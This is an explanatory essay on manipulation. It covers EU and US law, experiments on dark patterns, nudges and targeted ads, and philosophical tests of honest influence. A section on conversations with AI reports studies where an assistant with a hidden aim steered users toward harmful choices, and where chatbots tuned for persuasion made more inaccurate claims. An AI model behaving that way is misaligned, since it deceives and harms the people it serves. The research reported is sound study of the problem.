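European law now explicitly bans some manipulation by AI systems. According to the text in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

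The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but it did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. These have applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The word "manipulate" also appears in these bans, where it means altering an image.

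The condition about harm makes the ban on manipulative techniques much narrower than any philosophical account of what is wrong with manipulation. The ban probably wouldn't cover the online shop whose software learned to make customers feel guilty, because buying an unwanted pair of shoes isn't significant harm.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It targets dark patterns, which are interfaces that lead users into choices that benefit the designer but go against the users' own aims. The ban doesn't require significant harm. It covers platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, but not a shop that sells only its own goods, and it doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

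The United States has no general federal ban on manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission relies mainly on older rules against unfair and deceptive business practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Commission's claims that it had signed people up to its Prime service without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. Amazon didn't admit wrongdoing. In such a case, the Commission has to prove only that the company charged customers without clear consent or a simple way to stop, not that anyone manipulated them.

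## How much does manipulation change choices, and do people notice?

We can't tell from Amazon's settlement how many people joined Prime because of the website's design, since some of them would have joined anyway. To measure an influence, researchers need a comparison group that faces the same choice without it. To call the effect manipulation, they also need some evidence that people weren't simply responding to good reasons.

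### Dark patterns

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two large experiments with American adults. In the first, nearly 2,000 people answered questions about privacy and were then offered a data protection plan. They believed their own money was at stake. The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The page recommended accepting, and anyone who wanted to decline had to look under "other options" and then confirm that they didn't want to protect their data. People in a third group who tried to decline also had to sit through screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question.

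In the control group, 11.3 per cent accepted the plan. The mild dark patterns raised this to 25.8 per cent and the aggressive ones to 41.9 per cent.

Some people in the third group may have accepted because they had learned something about identity theft, but that can't explain much of the effect. The second experiment tested different dark patterns separately, and trick questions, hidden information and obstruction worked especially well, even though a trick question gives people no reason to buy anything. In both experiments, the price of the plan also made no real difference once dark patterns were in use, though we would expect it to matter if people were weighing up the offer.

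Perhaps the participants didn't care much about the choice. A later experiment by Strahilevitz and others addressed this by telling half the participants to protect their privacy as much as possible. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the researchers built a convincing imitation of a streaming service and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up, making six privacy choices on the way. Some saw an ordinary sign-up page, while others had to make extra clicks to protect their data or saw repeated requests to reconsider.

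University of Chicago Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* reports that the goal researchers gave participants offered some protection, but the dark patterns still worked on them. This is better evidence of manipulation than a high sign-up rate, because the participants had a known goal and the design led them to act against it. However, people may try harder to defend their own goals than one set by researchers.

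When researchers showed people cookie notices without dark patterns, more than half still chose "accept all". A study without this comparison group could easily exaggerate the effect of dark patterns.

### Nudges

Researchers have far more evidence about nudges, but they disagree about what it shows. Many nudges work by the same means as dark patterns, such as defaults and extra effort, though not every nudge is manipulative. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average difference of 0.43 standard deviations (*d* = 0.43) between nudged and comparison groups. This means that the average person in the nudged group scored higher than about two thirds of the comparison group.

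Published studies may give a misleading average, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. An effect of 0.04 means that the average nudged person scores higher than about 52 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if nudging had no effect.

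The correction cut the average effect of nudges that inform people from 0.25 to zero. It cut the average for nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, from 0.58 to 0.12, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 0.43. If nudges do work, the ones that give people the least information seem to work best. Giving people little information doesn't make a nudge manipulative. In one of the studies in the collection, cafeteria customers ate more on days when they were served larger portions, but nobody hid the size of the portions from them.

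Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero doesn't mean that nudges never work. Maier and colleagues' model implies that the true effects vary widely, and they acknowledge that some nudges might be effective. Their correction also assumes that true effects spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, since 91 per cent of the published effects are positive, many negative results must have gone unpublished. But the data can't rule out another explanation, that there were few negative results to begin with, and most nudges do almost nothing while a few do a lot.

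This is a fair criticism of the headline "no evidence for nudging", but Replication Index's alternative figures need equal care. It calculates that, in the same model, the nudges that push people in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. That average would be positive even if the effects of all nudges varied around zero, because it leaves out the negative ones. A government choosing a nudge can't know in advance that it will work in the intended direction. The blog Data Colada argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless, with or without a correction.

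We can avoid much of this dispute by looking at trials whose results are all available. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two "nudge units", which test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises their findings from 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up of whatever the government was encouraging by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in trials published in academic journals. The smaller effect is still real, and a government that writes to a million people might pay for a letter that persuades another 14,000 of them.

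Publication bias is also a problem for broader reviews. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering about 30 million people. The average effect of nudges was 0.27, but one method of correcting for bias put it at 0.29 and another at 0.004. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 6,327 randomised trials of nudges, incentives and other methods. Correcting for bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063.

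### Facebook feeds and personality

In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would affect their emotions. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. In his book, Sunstein concludes from the experiment that a platform could probably make its users sadder or happier.

The experiment's figures suggest that this power is very small. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The effect size was *d* = 0.02, half the corrected average for nudges. They argued that small effects add up across a network of Facebook's size, which is true of the total but doesn't mean that any particular user felt much different. The experiment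 also measured people's words, not their feelings, and people may write more gloomily among gloomy friends without feeling any worse.

The users didn't know that Facebook was filtering their feeds to affect their mood, so under Susser and colleagues' definition this was probably an attempt at manipulation. The posts were genuine, though, so some users may have written less cheerfully because they learned that their friends were having a bad week.

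Many people were more alarmed by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data about roughly 87 million Facebook users and hoped to use their personalities to influence them. Sunstein reports what the company believed it could do, but this is weak evidence that the service works, because the company was selling it.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) provided better evidence in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. In three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people, they matched Facebook advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to experience, which they inferred from what users had "liked". Matched advertisements produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or untargeted ones. But the advertisements for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million women and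 led to only 390 purchases.

Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software decides which users see an advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than the wording they saw. Even if the effect is real, tailoring isn't always manipulation, since an advertisement might tell an outgoing person about a feature that would suit her. But the beauty advertisements differed mostly in mood and slogan, which give a customer little reason to prefer one lipstick to another.

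Tailoring seems to add less in politics. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages changed people's views, but messages tailored to a reader's demographic and political details were, on average, no more persuasive than untailored ones.

### Conversations with AI

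A chatbot, like a human manipulator, can adapt to each reply. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some had a neutral assistant, while others had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards an option that was bad for them.

In the financial decisions, 62.3 per cent of responses shifted towards harmful options after a conversation with the manipulative assistant, compared with 35.8 per cent after one with the neutral assistant. The figures for the emotional decisions were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. A third assistant, which also had a list of established psychological tactics, was no more effective than the one with only the hidden aim.

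These differences are much larger than those for nudges. Of the AI experiments, this is also the clearest case of manipulation, because the assistant concealed its purpose and worked against the user. But the decisions were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own savings than with an invented budget.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasiveness made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Personalisation had a much smaller effect. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims.

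The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So although this sounds like rational persuasion, presumably some participants changed their minds because of sound evidence and others because of false statements that looked just like it. The change in opinion is the same size either way, so we can't use it to measure how much manipulation occurred.

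Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence, so they persuaded people largely by giving apparent reasons rather than by charm or emotional pressure. Whether that was honest depends on how accurate the reasons were, and chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates.

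Sabour's assistants and these political chatbots ran on models that are now at least a year old. Newer models may well be more persuasive, so these figures are not a safe upper limit.

### Do people notice?

People are often wrong about what influences them. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan et al., 2008) surveyed 810 Californians about why they saved energy. Their beliefs about how much their neighbours saved predicted how much they saved themselves better than their other beliefs did, yet they rated their neighbours as the least important reason.

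The researchers then hung messages on people's front doors. Different households read that saving energy protects the environment, benefits future generations, saves money, or is something most of their neighbours already do. A control group received only energy-saving tips. Electricity use changed most in the homes that read about their neighbours, though residents rated this message the least motivating.

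Messages about other people don't always have a large effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* combined 89 studies of such messages about health and found a small effect that disappeared after correction for publication bias. Nolan's message also wasn't necessarily manipulative, since it gave people a fact and let them draw their own conclusions. But if people can overlook the influence of a sentence they read on their own front door, asking them is unlikely to reveal whether a hidden influence affected them.

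People also tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. *Understanding the Third-Person Perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) combined 106 studies and found a moderate average effect (*r* = 0.31). Any one person may be right about this, but most people can't be harder to influence than the typical person.

Whether people notice dark patterns depends largely on how they encounter them. In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, Di Geronimo and colleagues (2020) found dark patterns in 95 per cent of 240 popular apps. They also showed 589 people short recordings of apps in use. When an app contained dark patterns, 55 per cent of viewers didn't notice any malicious design, 20 per cent were unsure, and 25 per cent spotted something. Participants did better in *"I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it"* (Bongard-Blanchy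 and colleagues, 2021), where 59 per cent of 406 people recognised at least five of nine manipulative designs. People probably find a trick more easily in a picture they have been asked to examine than in an app they are trying to use.

The designs that people notice aren't always the ones that affect them most. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, aggressive dark patterns made people angry, but mild ones more than doubled sign-ups without a comparable backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to prefer the mild ones.

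People aren't much better at noticing lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying, without training or special equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Most of these experiments involved strangers and gave the judges no way to check the facts, so people might catch more lies when they can ask others about what they've been told.

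Noticing an influence may not stop it from working. Bongard-Blanchy's participants generally knew that manipulative designs could affect them, but this didn't enable them to resist. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that nudges work about equally well with or without disclosure, and that their effect depends instead on whether the person already wanted the option the nudge favours. This is reassuring about some nudges, since it suggests that they often help people do what they already meant to do, but not about nudges that push people away from what they want.

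### Is a changed choice a loss of autonomy?

None of these experiments directly measured autonomy. In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) criticise researchers who show that a technology manipulates people and then assume that it makes them less autonomous. They think someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need separate evidence of a loss of autonomy. Hancock also co-authored the Facebook experiment.

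Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social expectations. It reminds a user called Cordula of her goals, points out where convention may have shaped them, and prompts her to reconsider. She ends up dropping several old friends and training for a triathlon. She has thought about these changes and endorses them, and she responds well to reasons. Even so, Klenk and Hancock think the app has too much influence over her life and seems to be manipulating her.

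The example isn't entirely convincing, because someone could reasonably say that the app isn't manipulating Cordula. She knows what it is for, it doesn't trick or pressure her, and she could delete it. Klenk and Hancock also consider only accounts on which autonomy depends on how people assess their motives or respond to reasons. Raz makes freedom from manipulation part of autonomy, so his account needs no further evidence that manipulation undermines it.

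But they are right about the limits of the experiments. If a design raises sign-ups from 11 to 26 per cent, we can't tell from the increase how many of the extra customers wanted the plan but would never have got round to signing up, and how many clicked the wrong button.

Klenk and Hancock propose studying which experiences make people feel that their autonomy is compromised. This would be worth knowing, but feelings can be misleading too. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked people how much control they felt they had over their data. People who needed extra clicks to reach the privacy-friendly option felt more in control than those who didn't, perhaps because they had more buttons to press.

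A better measurement would compare people's choices with their own aims, as reported before the influence began. Asking afterwards may be too late, because the influence may have changed those aims. Sally, for example, woke up with a murderer's values and would have told any researcher that she was doing what she wanted.

Researchers could also test whether people still respond to reasons. Luguri and Strahilevitz did something close to this by varying the price. If a higher price normally puts customers off but makes no difference once the page includes a trick question, the page has probably interfered with their judgement rather than just drawn their attention to a good offer.

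Finally, researchers could explain the influence and let people choose again. In an experiment on cookie notices, people who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data than a control group and were worse at remembering what they had agreed to. Once reminded, they regretted their choice more often. Regret alone isn't proof, because people may dislike any choice after hearing that someone influenced it. So researchers would also need to tell a comparison group about an innocent influence and see how many change their minds.

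The online shop whose software learned to send guilt-inducing messages could run such a test cheaply. It could ask customers what they planned to buy, then send some of them the message about the disappointed staff and others a plain reminder, varying the discount in both groups. A week later it could tell everyone how it had chosen their message and offer a full refund. Suppose the guilt-inducing message sold more shoes, but the customers who received it ignored the discount and returned the shoes far more often than the reminder group. The shop would then have good evidence that it had overridden their judgement.

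## How can someone tell that an influence is manipulative?

The online shop can test its messages on thousands of customers, but a customer sees only the message she receives. People are little better than chance at spotting lies. Most definitions of manipulation don't help her directly either, because they depend on something she can't observe, such as what the sender intended, but she can turn them into questions.

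Robert Goodin suggested two questions in 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Is the influence deceptive, and is it contrary to the presumed will of the person it affects? The target can usually answer the second question better than anyone else, but the first is hard for her to answer because deception works only while she doesn't notice it. She needs something more specific to look for.

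### Two conditions for honest influence

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea, who write about manipulation in politics, think that an influence is free of manipulation if it meets two conditions, and only if it meets both:

- **Suitable reasons:** the influencer himself thinks that the reasons he offers support what he is recommending.
- **Testimonial honesty:** he intends to give truthful and relevant information, and not to hide anything pertinent to his intentions.

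The first condition doesn't require him to follow his own advice. A recovering alcoholic can recommend a local brewery over a big one without manipulating anyone. The condition also doesn't require good reasons. Someone who recommends a vaccine because none of his vaccinated friends have caught the disease offers weak evidence, but he is honest if he finds it convincing. James fails the condition because he didn't think his arguments against God's existence gave Jacques a reason to die.

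The second condition doesn't require the influencer to tell the target everything. Dowding and Oprea suggest that the influencer ask himself what he would want to know if the decision were his. The target can also ask what he would want to know, and then check whether the influencer has left any of it out.

Both conditions concern what the influencer believes and intends, so the target has to infer from the influencer's behavior whether they are met. In one of Dowding and Oprea's examples, Fox News commentators attacked vaccine mandates almost every day, while the company required its unvaccinated employees to take a daily Covid test. People who don't act on the reasons they give others may not believe those reasons. This is only a clue, since a commentator may disagree with his employer's policy.

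The manipulator may also be someone other than the person the target hears from. A friend who sincerely passes on a false rumour meets both conditions, but whoever invented the rumour may have manipulated everyone who heard it, including the friend. It therefore helps to ask where a claim came from as well as whether the person repeating it is sincere.

### A tax letter, a default and a deadline

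In 2011 the British tax authority added a sentence to some of its reminders to people who were late with their tax: "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time." Dowding and Oprea report that this raised payment by 4.5 per cent. *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017), which describes the trial, reports that the effect varied with the wording. Among 101,471 late payers, the sentence alone raised the share who paid within 23 days by 1.3 percentage points, and a version that said "people in the UK" raised it by 2.1 points. The largest increase, 5.1 points, came from a version that also told recipients they were in "the very small minority" who hadn't paid yet.

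The first condition depends on whether the officials who approved the letter think that other people's punctuality is a reason to pay. They may well think so, since it seems unfair to leave the bill to everyone else. The second depends on whether the figure is true and relevant. Dowding and Oprea find it plausible that the letter meets both conditions, but a careful recipient might still wonder who the nine out of ten are. The letters went to people who have to pay their own tax bills, while employers deduct most British income tax before they pay their staff. If the figure included those employees, it would be weak evidence of how punctually people like her pay.

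An unannounced default is harder to assess, because nobody offers the target any reasons. Suppose a government registers all its citizens as organ donors unless they opt out, and doesn't tell them. This fails the second condition, because a government that tells people nothing can't be trying to inform them. Dowding and Oprea conclude that unexplained arrangements like this are generally manipulative, though some are only mildly so.

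A hypothetical disclosure test can help us judge how manipulative an influence is. We imagine the influencer honestly stating what he is doing and why, then consider how embarrassed he would be and whether the target would feel manipulated. For example, a government that registers people as organ donors by default might say, "We have registered you as a donor because few people change the setting, and we want more organs for transplants." Most health ministers could say this comfortably, and a citizen who supports donation probably wouldn't mind. A citizen with religious objections would mind much more. A supermarket might be more reluctant to announce that it sells the shelves at eye level to the highest bidder.

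The government can also actually tell people about the default. Singapore writes to its citizens and permanent residents over 21 about organ donation, which makes the default more like an open recommendation.

Suppose a salesman tells a woman that the price of a kitchen will go up tonight, though he knows it won't. He meets the first condition, because he would accept a real price rise as a reason to buy today, but he fails the second because he is lying. If he disclosed what he was doing, he would say, "The price will be the same tomorrow, but I don't want you to look elsewhere," and the deadline would no longer influence her. Whether disclosure would end the influence seems a better test than whether it would embarrass him, since a shameless salesman might admit anything.

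She might also find out for herself, perhaps by seeing the same "last day" offer a week later. The trick would then fail, but the salesman would be just as manipulative, because he still meant to deceive her. If he had told her the truth himself, he would have shown that he was willing to let her decide with the facts. This is why Dowding and Oprea think an influence can become less manipulative if the influencer discloses it, but not if the target discovers it. For the same reason, they don't think it is enough that a watchful person could detect a nudge. She might notice it without learning the reasons behind it, and it may still affect her. A Twitter user may know that the algorithm promotes posts that will make her angry and still get angry.

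The case is less clear if the shop really does raise the price at midnight, purely to stop customers from comparing offers. The deadline is then real, but the salesman is hiding the reason for it. She could ask him why the price is going up, and if a supplier is charging more, he can easily say so. But even if he admitted the real purpose, she would still have to pay more tomorrow, so the influence would still work.

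### What the tests miss

The nagging teenager passes both conditions. He sincerely thinks that his friends' having phones is a reason for him to have one, he says nothing false, and everybody knows what he wants. Announcing "I'm going to keep asking until you give in" would only make his nagging more effective. Mike passes too if he honestly believes that Janice ought to feel terrible about her holiday. Dowding and Oprea say that their conditions are sufficient for influence not to be manipulative, so they would have to say that neither the teenager nor Mike is manipulating anyone, which is hard to accept.

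Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe such cases better. They say that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying mainly to convince the target in good faith and instead tries mainly to "procure or engineer the needed assent" by working on motives he thinks he can manipulate. The target can look for this change by asking, "What happens if I say no?" Someone who is trying to convince her will answer her objections and may eventually accept that she disagrees, whereas the teenager ignores her objections and starts again after dinner.

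She can also ask whether she would still agree if refusing had no unpleasant consequences for her. If she wouldn't, she can ask who created those consequences and why. A woman may go to a friend's wedding mainly because the friend would be sad if she stayed away, but the friend wouldn't be sad in order to make her come. Irving, by contrast, sulks *so that* Tonya will do X. The difference can be hard to see when someone is truly hurt and also uses the hurt to get their way, as Mike may be doing.

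This question also helps identify possible pressure in the tax letter that the two conditions don't cover. In a follow-up experiment, Hallsworth and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by the "very small minority" version than by the one that mentioned only the UK, though they didn't think the authority was any more likely to catch them. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that a sense of threat contributed to the results. If it did, that version worked partly through pressure, even though it was as honest as the others.

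### How much is a warning sign worth?

People often can't ask any of these questions, or can't trust the answers, so they rely on warning signs such as flattery or time pressure. A simple calculation shows how much these signs can mislead them.

If most approaches are honest, even a fairly good sign of manipulation can appear more often in honest approaches than in manipulative ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one approach in ten is manipulative, and that the influencer hurries the target in 80 per cent of manipulative approaches and 20 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100 approaches, 8 of the 10 manipulative ones and 18 of the 90 honest ones would then involve hurrying. A target who treated all 26 hurried approaches as manipulation would be wrong in 18 cases, or about 69 per cent of the time.

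A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose that flattery has the same frequencies and that, among both honest and manipulative influencers, hurried ones are no more likely to flatter than unhurried ones. Then 64 per cent of the 10 manipulative approaches (6.4) and 4 per cent of the 90 honest ones (3.6) show both signs, so 64 per cent of the approaches with both signs are manipulative.

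But signs often aren't independent. If a company trains all its salespeople to hurry and flatter every customer, a customer who has noticed the hurry learns almost nothing from the flattery. If one sign never appears without the other, the probability of manipulation after seeing both is still only 31 per cent.

The answer also depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If half of all unexpected calls about investments are manipulative, a call made in the same hurried manner is 80 per cent likely to be manipulative. A target should therefore worry more about hurry from a stranger selling shares than from a colleague with a report to finish.

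A sign of manipulation doesn't need to be common to be useful, as long as it is rare among honest people. Suppose that one approach in ten is manipulative, and that half of manipulative approaches contain a false deadline, but only one honest approach in a hundred does, perhaps by mistake. Then an approach with a false deadline is about 85 per cent likely to be manipulative. Checking whether a deadline is real is therefore much more useful than noticing that there is one.

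These figures would change once people knew about them. If customers learned to distrust flattery, manipulative salespeople would stop using it, and flattery would become a much less useful sign of manipulation.

### When the target doubts her own judgement

All of this assumes that the target can trust what she notices, and gaslighting attacks that trust. The word comes from *Gas Light*, the 1938 play on which the film about Gregory and Paula is based. Kirk-Giannini recounts in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* that the wife in the play sees the gas lights dim while her husband is out secretly searching the apartment above for jewels, and he tries to convince her that she imagined it.

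Abramson (2024), in *On Gaslighting*, distinguishes gaslighting from ordinary lying because the gaslighter is trying to drive his target crazy. Her earlier work adds that he may not be aware of trying to. Spear (2020), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, says the gaslighter seeks control by undermining the target's view of herself as an independent judge. Spear also disagrees with Abramson about how far gaslighting is a matter of knowledge and evidence. He thinks these are an essential part of gaslighting, and for the purpose of detection he seems to be right. The wife in the play has to decide whether to believe her eyes or her husband, and it is normally sensible to doubt yourself a little when someone you trust disagrees.

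Suppose the target's husband tells her that she imagines things, and she comes to believe that she "sees" pressure in 80 per cent of honest approaches, as often as in manipulative ones. She would reason correctly from this false belief that noticing pressure is no evidence of manipulation, and would still put the chance of manipulation at 10 per cent however much pressure she noticed.

A woman whose husband is gaslighting her needs evidence that doesn't depend on the judgement he has attacked, such as a diary she wrote at the time. In the 1944 film Gaslight, Paula begins to trust herself again when a detective sees the lights dim too. A woman in this position can also notice what her husband is disputing. Someone who honestly disagrees usually disputes a particular claim and is glad to check it, while a gaslighter disputes her fitness to judge and discourages her from asking anyone else.

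It helps to know the word "gaslighting". *Are you gaslighting me?*, a paper about how people recognise gaslighting, argues that those who know the concept can at least name what is happening as unjust, though knowing it may not make them completely immune. But people also use the word too loosely. Philosophy News quotes a dictionary definition that covers grossly misleading someone for one's own advantage, which would include every swindle. Veronica Ivy applies the term when a hearer tells a speaker that she is overreacting or misinterpreting events. But a friend may say the same thing because it is true, so the words alone don't show whether someone is gaslighting.

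### Using "manipulation" to dismiss a choice

Outsiders can also see manipulation where there is none. Skwire thinks Akerlof and Shiller do this in *Phishing for Phools*, their 2015 book about how markets exploit people. They criticise the bakery chain Cinnabon, for example, for tempting people in airports with the smell of fresh cinnamon rolls. In *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, a post for Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Skwire objects above all to the book's "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than Akerlof and Shiller.

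Part of the problem is their definition. According to a Cato Institute review, they use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisherman's interest but not the target's, so it depends only on who benefits. They complain, for instance, that car salesmen get one buyer in three to pay $2,000 more than the lowest price the salesmen would accept. Some of those buyers may have believed a lie, and others may just dislike haggling, but by this definition the salesmen have "phished" them all.

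Akerlof and Shiller know that their view may sound condescending. According to Sunstein's review in The New York Review of Books, they answer that people make many bad decisions with results that no one could possibly want. This fits a gambler who knows the odds, hates his habit and can't stop, because he says himself that he doesn't want it. It is much less convincing for people who buy the rolls, because, as a reviewer for Econlib points out, the book doesn't show that they would rather not buy them.

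Outsiders can sometimes recognise manipulation, even if Skwire's criticism is right. Othello's friends could have seen what Iago was doing long before Othello did. But an outsider should be able to say what an honest disclosure would have changed, as well as point to something the influencer did. Cinnabon could put up a sign saying, "We let the smell out so that you'll want one," and probably sell nearly as many rolls. If the company hid the rolls' calorie count, that would be a more serious complaint, and we could test it by telling customers the count and seeing who still wanted one.

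The outsider also has to be willing to hear that the person stands by her choice. Suppose a woman decides to leave her husband, and he tells her that she wants to go only because her sister has manipulated her. He could be right. But if he can't say what the sister did, and wouldn't accept any answer his wife gave as her own opinion, he is undermining her judgement, as he accuses her sister of doing.

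## Can a perfectly rational agent be manipulated?

People are easy to manipulate partly because they reason imperfectly. They misread trick questions, feel guilty about small things and give in to nagging against their own judgement. If Noggle is right that all ordinary manipulation works by causing a mistake, someone who never made mistakes would be immune to it.

Economists and decision theorists study agents who are close to perfect rationality. These agents have consistent preferences, draw the right conclusions from their evidence and choose whatever best serves their aims. But they don't know everything, and other people may control what they find out.

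Drawing the right conclusions here means following Bayes' rule. We start with how likely a claim was before the evidence, then adjust for how much more often we would see that evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Counting cases is often the easiest way to apply the rule, as in the earlier example of influencers who hurry their targets.

### The prosecutor's inquiry

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether anyone could benefit from influencing a perfectly rational agent who knew exactly what they were trying to do. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, whether or not they are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants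 are guilty.

Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor ran an inquiry that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of his inquiry, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question. He can therefore get more convictions by designing an inquiry that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones.

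Out of 100 defendants, the inquiry incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is therefore 50 per cent likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the inquiry to get convictions.

This works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's estimates of guilt average 30 per cent. They do, since she ends up at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. The prosecutor can't make her more suspicious of defendants on average. But she would have acquitted at 30 per cent anyway, so he loses nothing when her estimate falls to zero, and he gains a conviction whenever it rises to 50.

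The inquiry benefits only the prosecutor, but the judge is no worse off by her own standard. When she acquitted everyone, she was right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. Now she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, but sends the other 30 innocent defendants to prison, so she is still right 70 per cent of the time.

The model assumes that the prosecutor has to report whatever he finds, and some real rules are similar. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies have to register the design of a trial before it begins. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a persuader could never do better under other rules of communication, as long as his audience is rational and understands how he chooses what to say. So no speech, hint or clever omission would get this prosecutor more than 60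 convictions in 100.

### Is the prosecutor manipulating the judge?

On several of the main accounts of manipulation, the prosecutor isn't manipulating the judge. He hides nothing, so his influence isn't covert, and disclosing his method and purpose would change nothing because she already knows both. He doesn't pressure her or bypass her reasoning. She also makes no mistake, because an incriminated defendant is 50 per cent likely to be guilty.

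On Klenk's account, the prosecutor does manipulate the judge, because he chose his inquiry to produce convictions, not to help her see whom she has reason to convict. He even made the inquiry less informative than it could have been. Gorin's definition probably covers him too, since he deliberately uses a method that doesn't reliably track guilt.

Barnhill's distinction between manipulating a person and manipulating a situation seems to describe the case best. The parent made going the best response by calling out to the children about a camping trip. The prosecutor similarly arranges the evidence so that convicting is a reasonable response. He controls the judge's verdicts without interfering with how she reaches them. If that counts as manipulation, even a perfectly rational agent can be manipulated.

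A stricter policy would protect the judge. Suppose she convicted only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor's best inquiry would then incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, and her verdicts would be right about 97 per cent of the time. But she would have to acquit a defendant who was 60 per cent likely to be guilty, even though she thought the acquittal was probably a mistake. The prosecutor would also have to know about the policy before he designed the inquiry.

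An outsider might be able to detect this kind of influence from the judge's record. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) works out when a person's choices are consistent with her having received information from an unseen persuader who was pursuing his own ends. The analyst has to know what she wants in each situation and how often she makes each choice. A judge's record would be consistent with such persuasion if she convicted every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. However, an honest but poor inquiry could produce the same record.

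### Three good results out of ten

The prosecutor has to design his inquiry before he knows the results, but a seller can often see the results first and then choose which ones to show. Suppose a company has tested a stain remover ten times. Each trial has a 70 per cent chance of a favourable result if the product works, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. The company shows three favourable trials to a customer who had thought the product was as likely to work as not.

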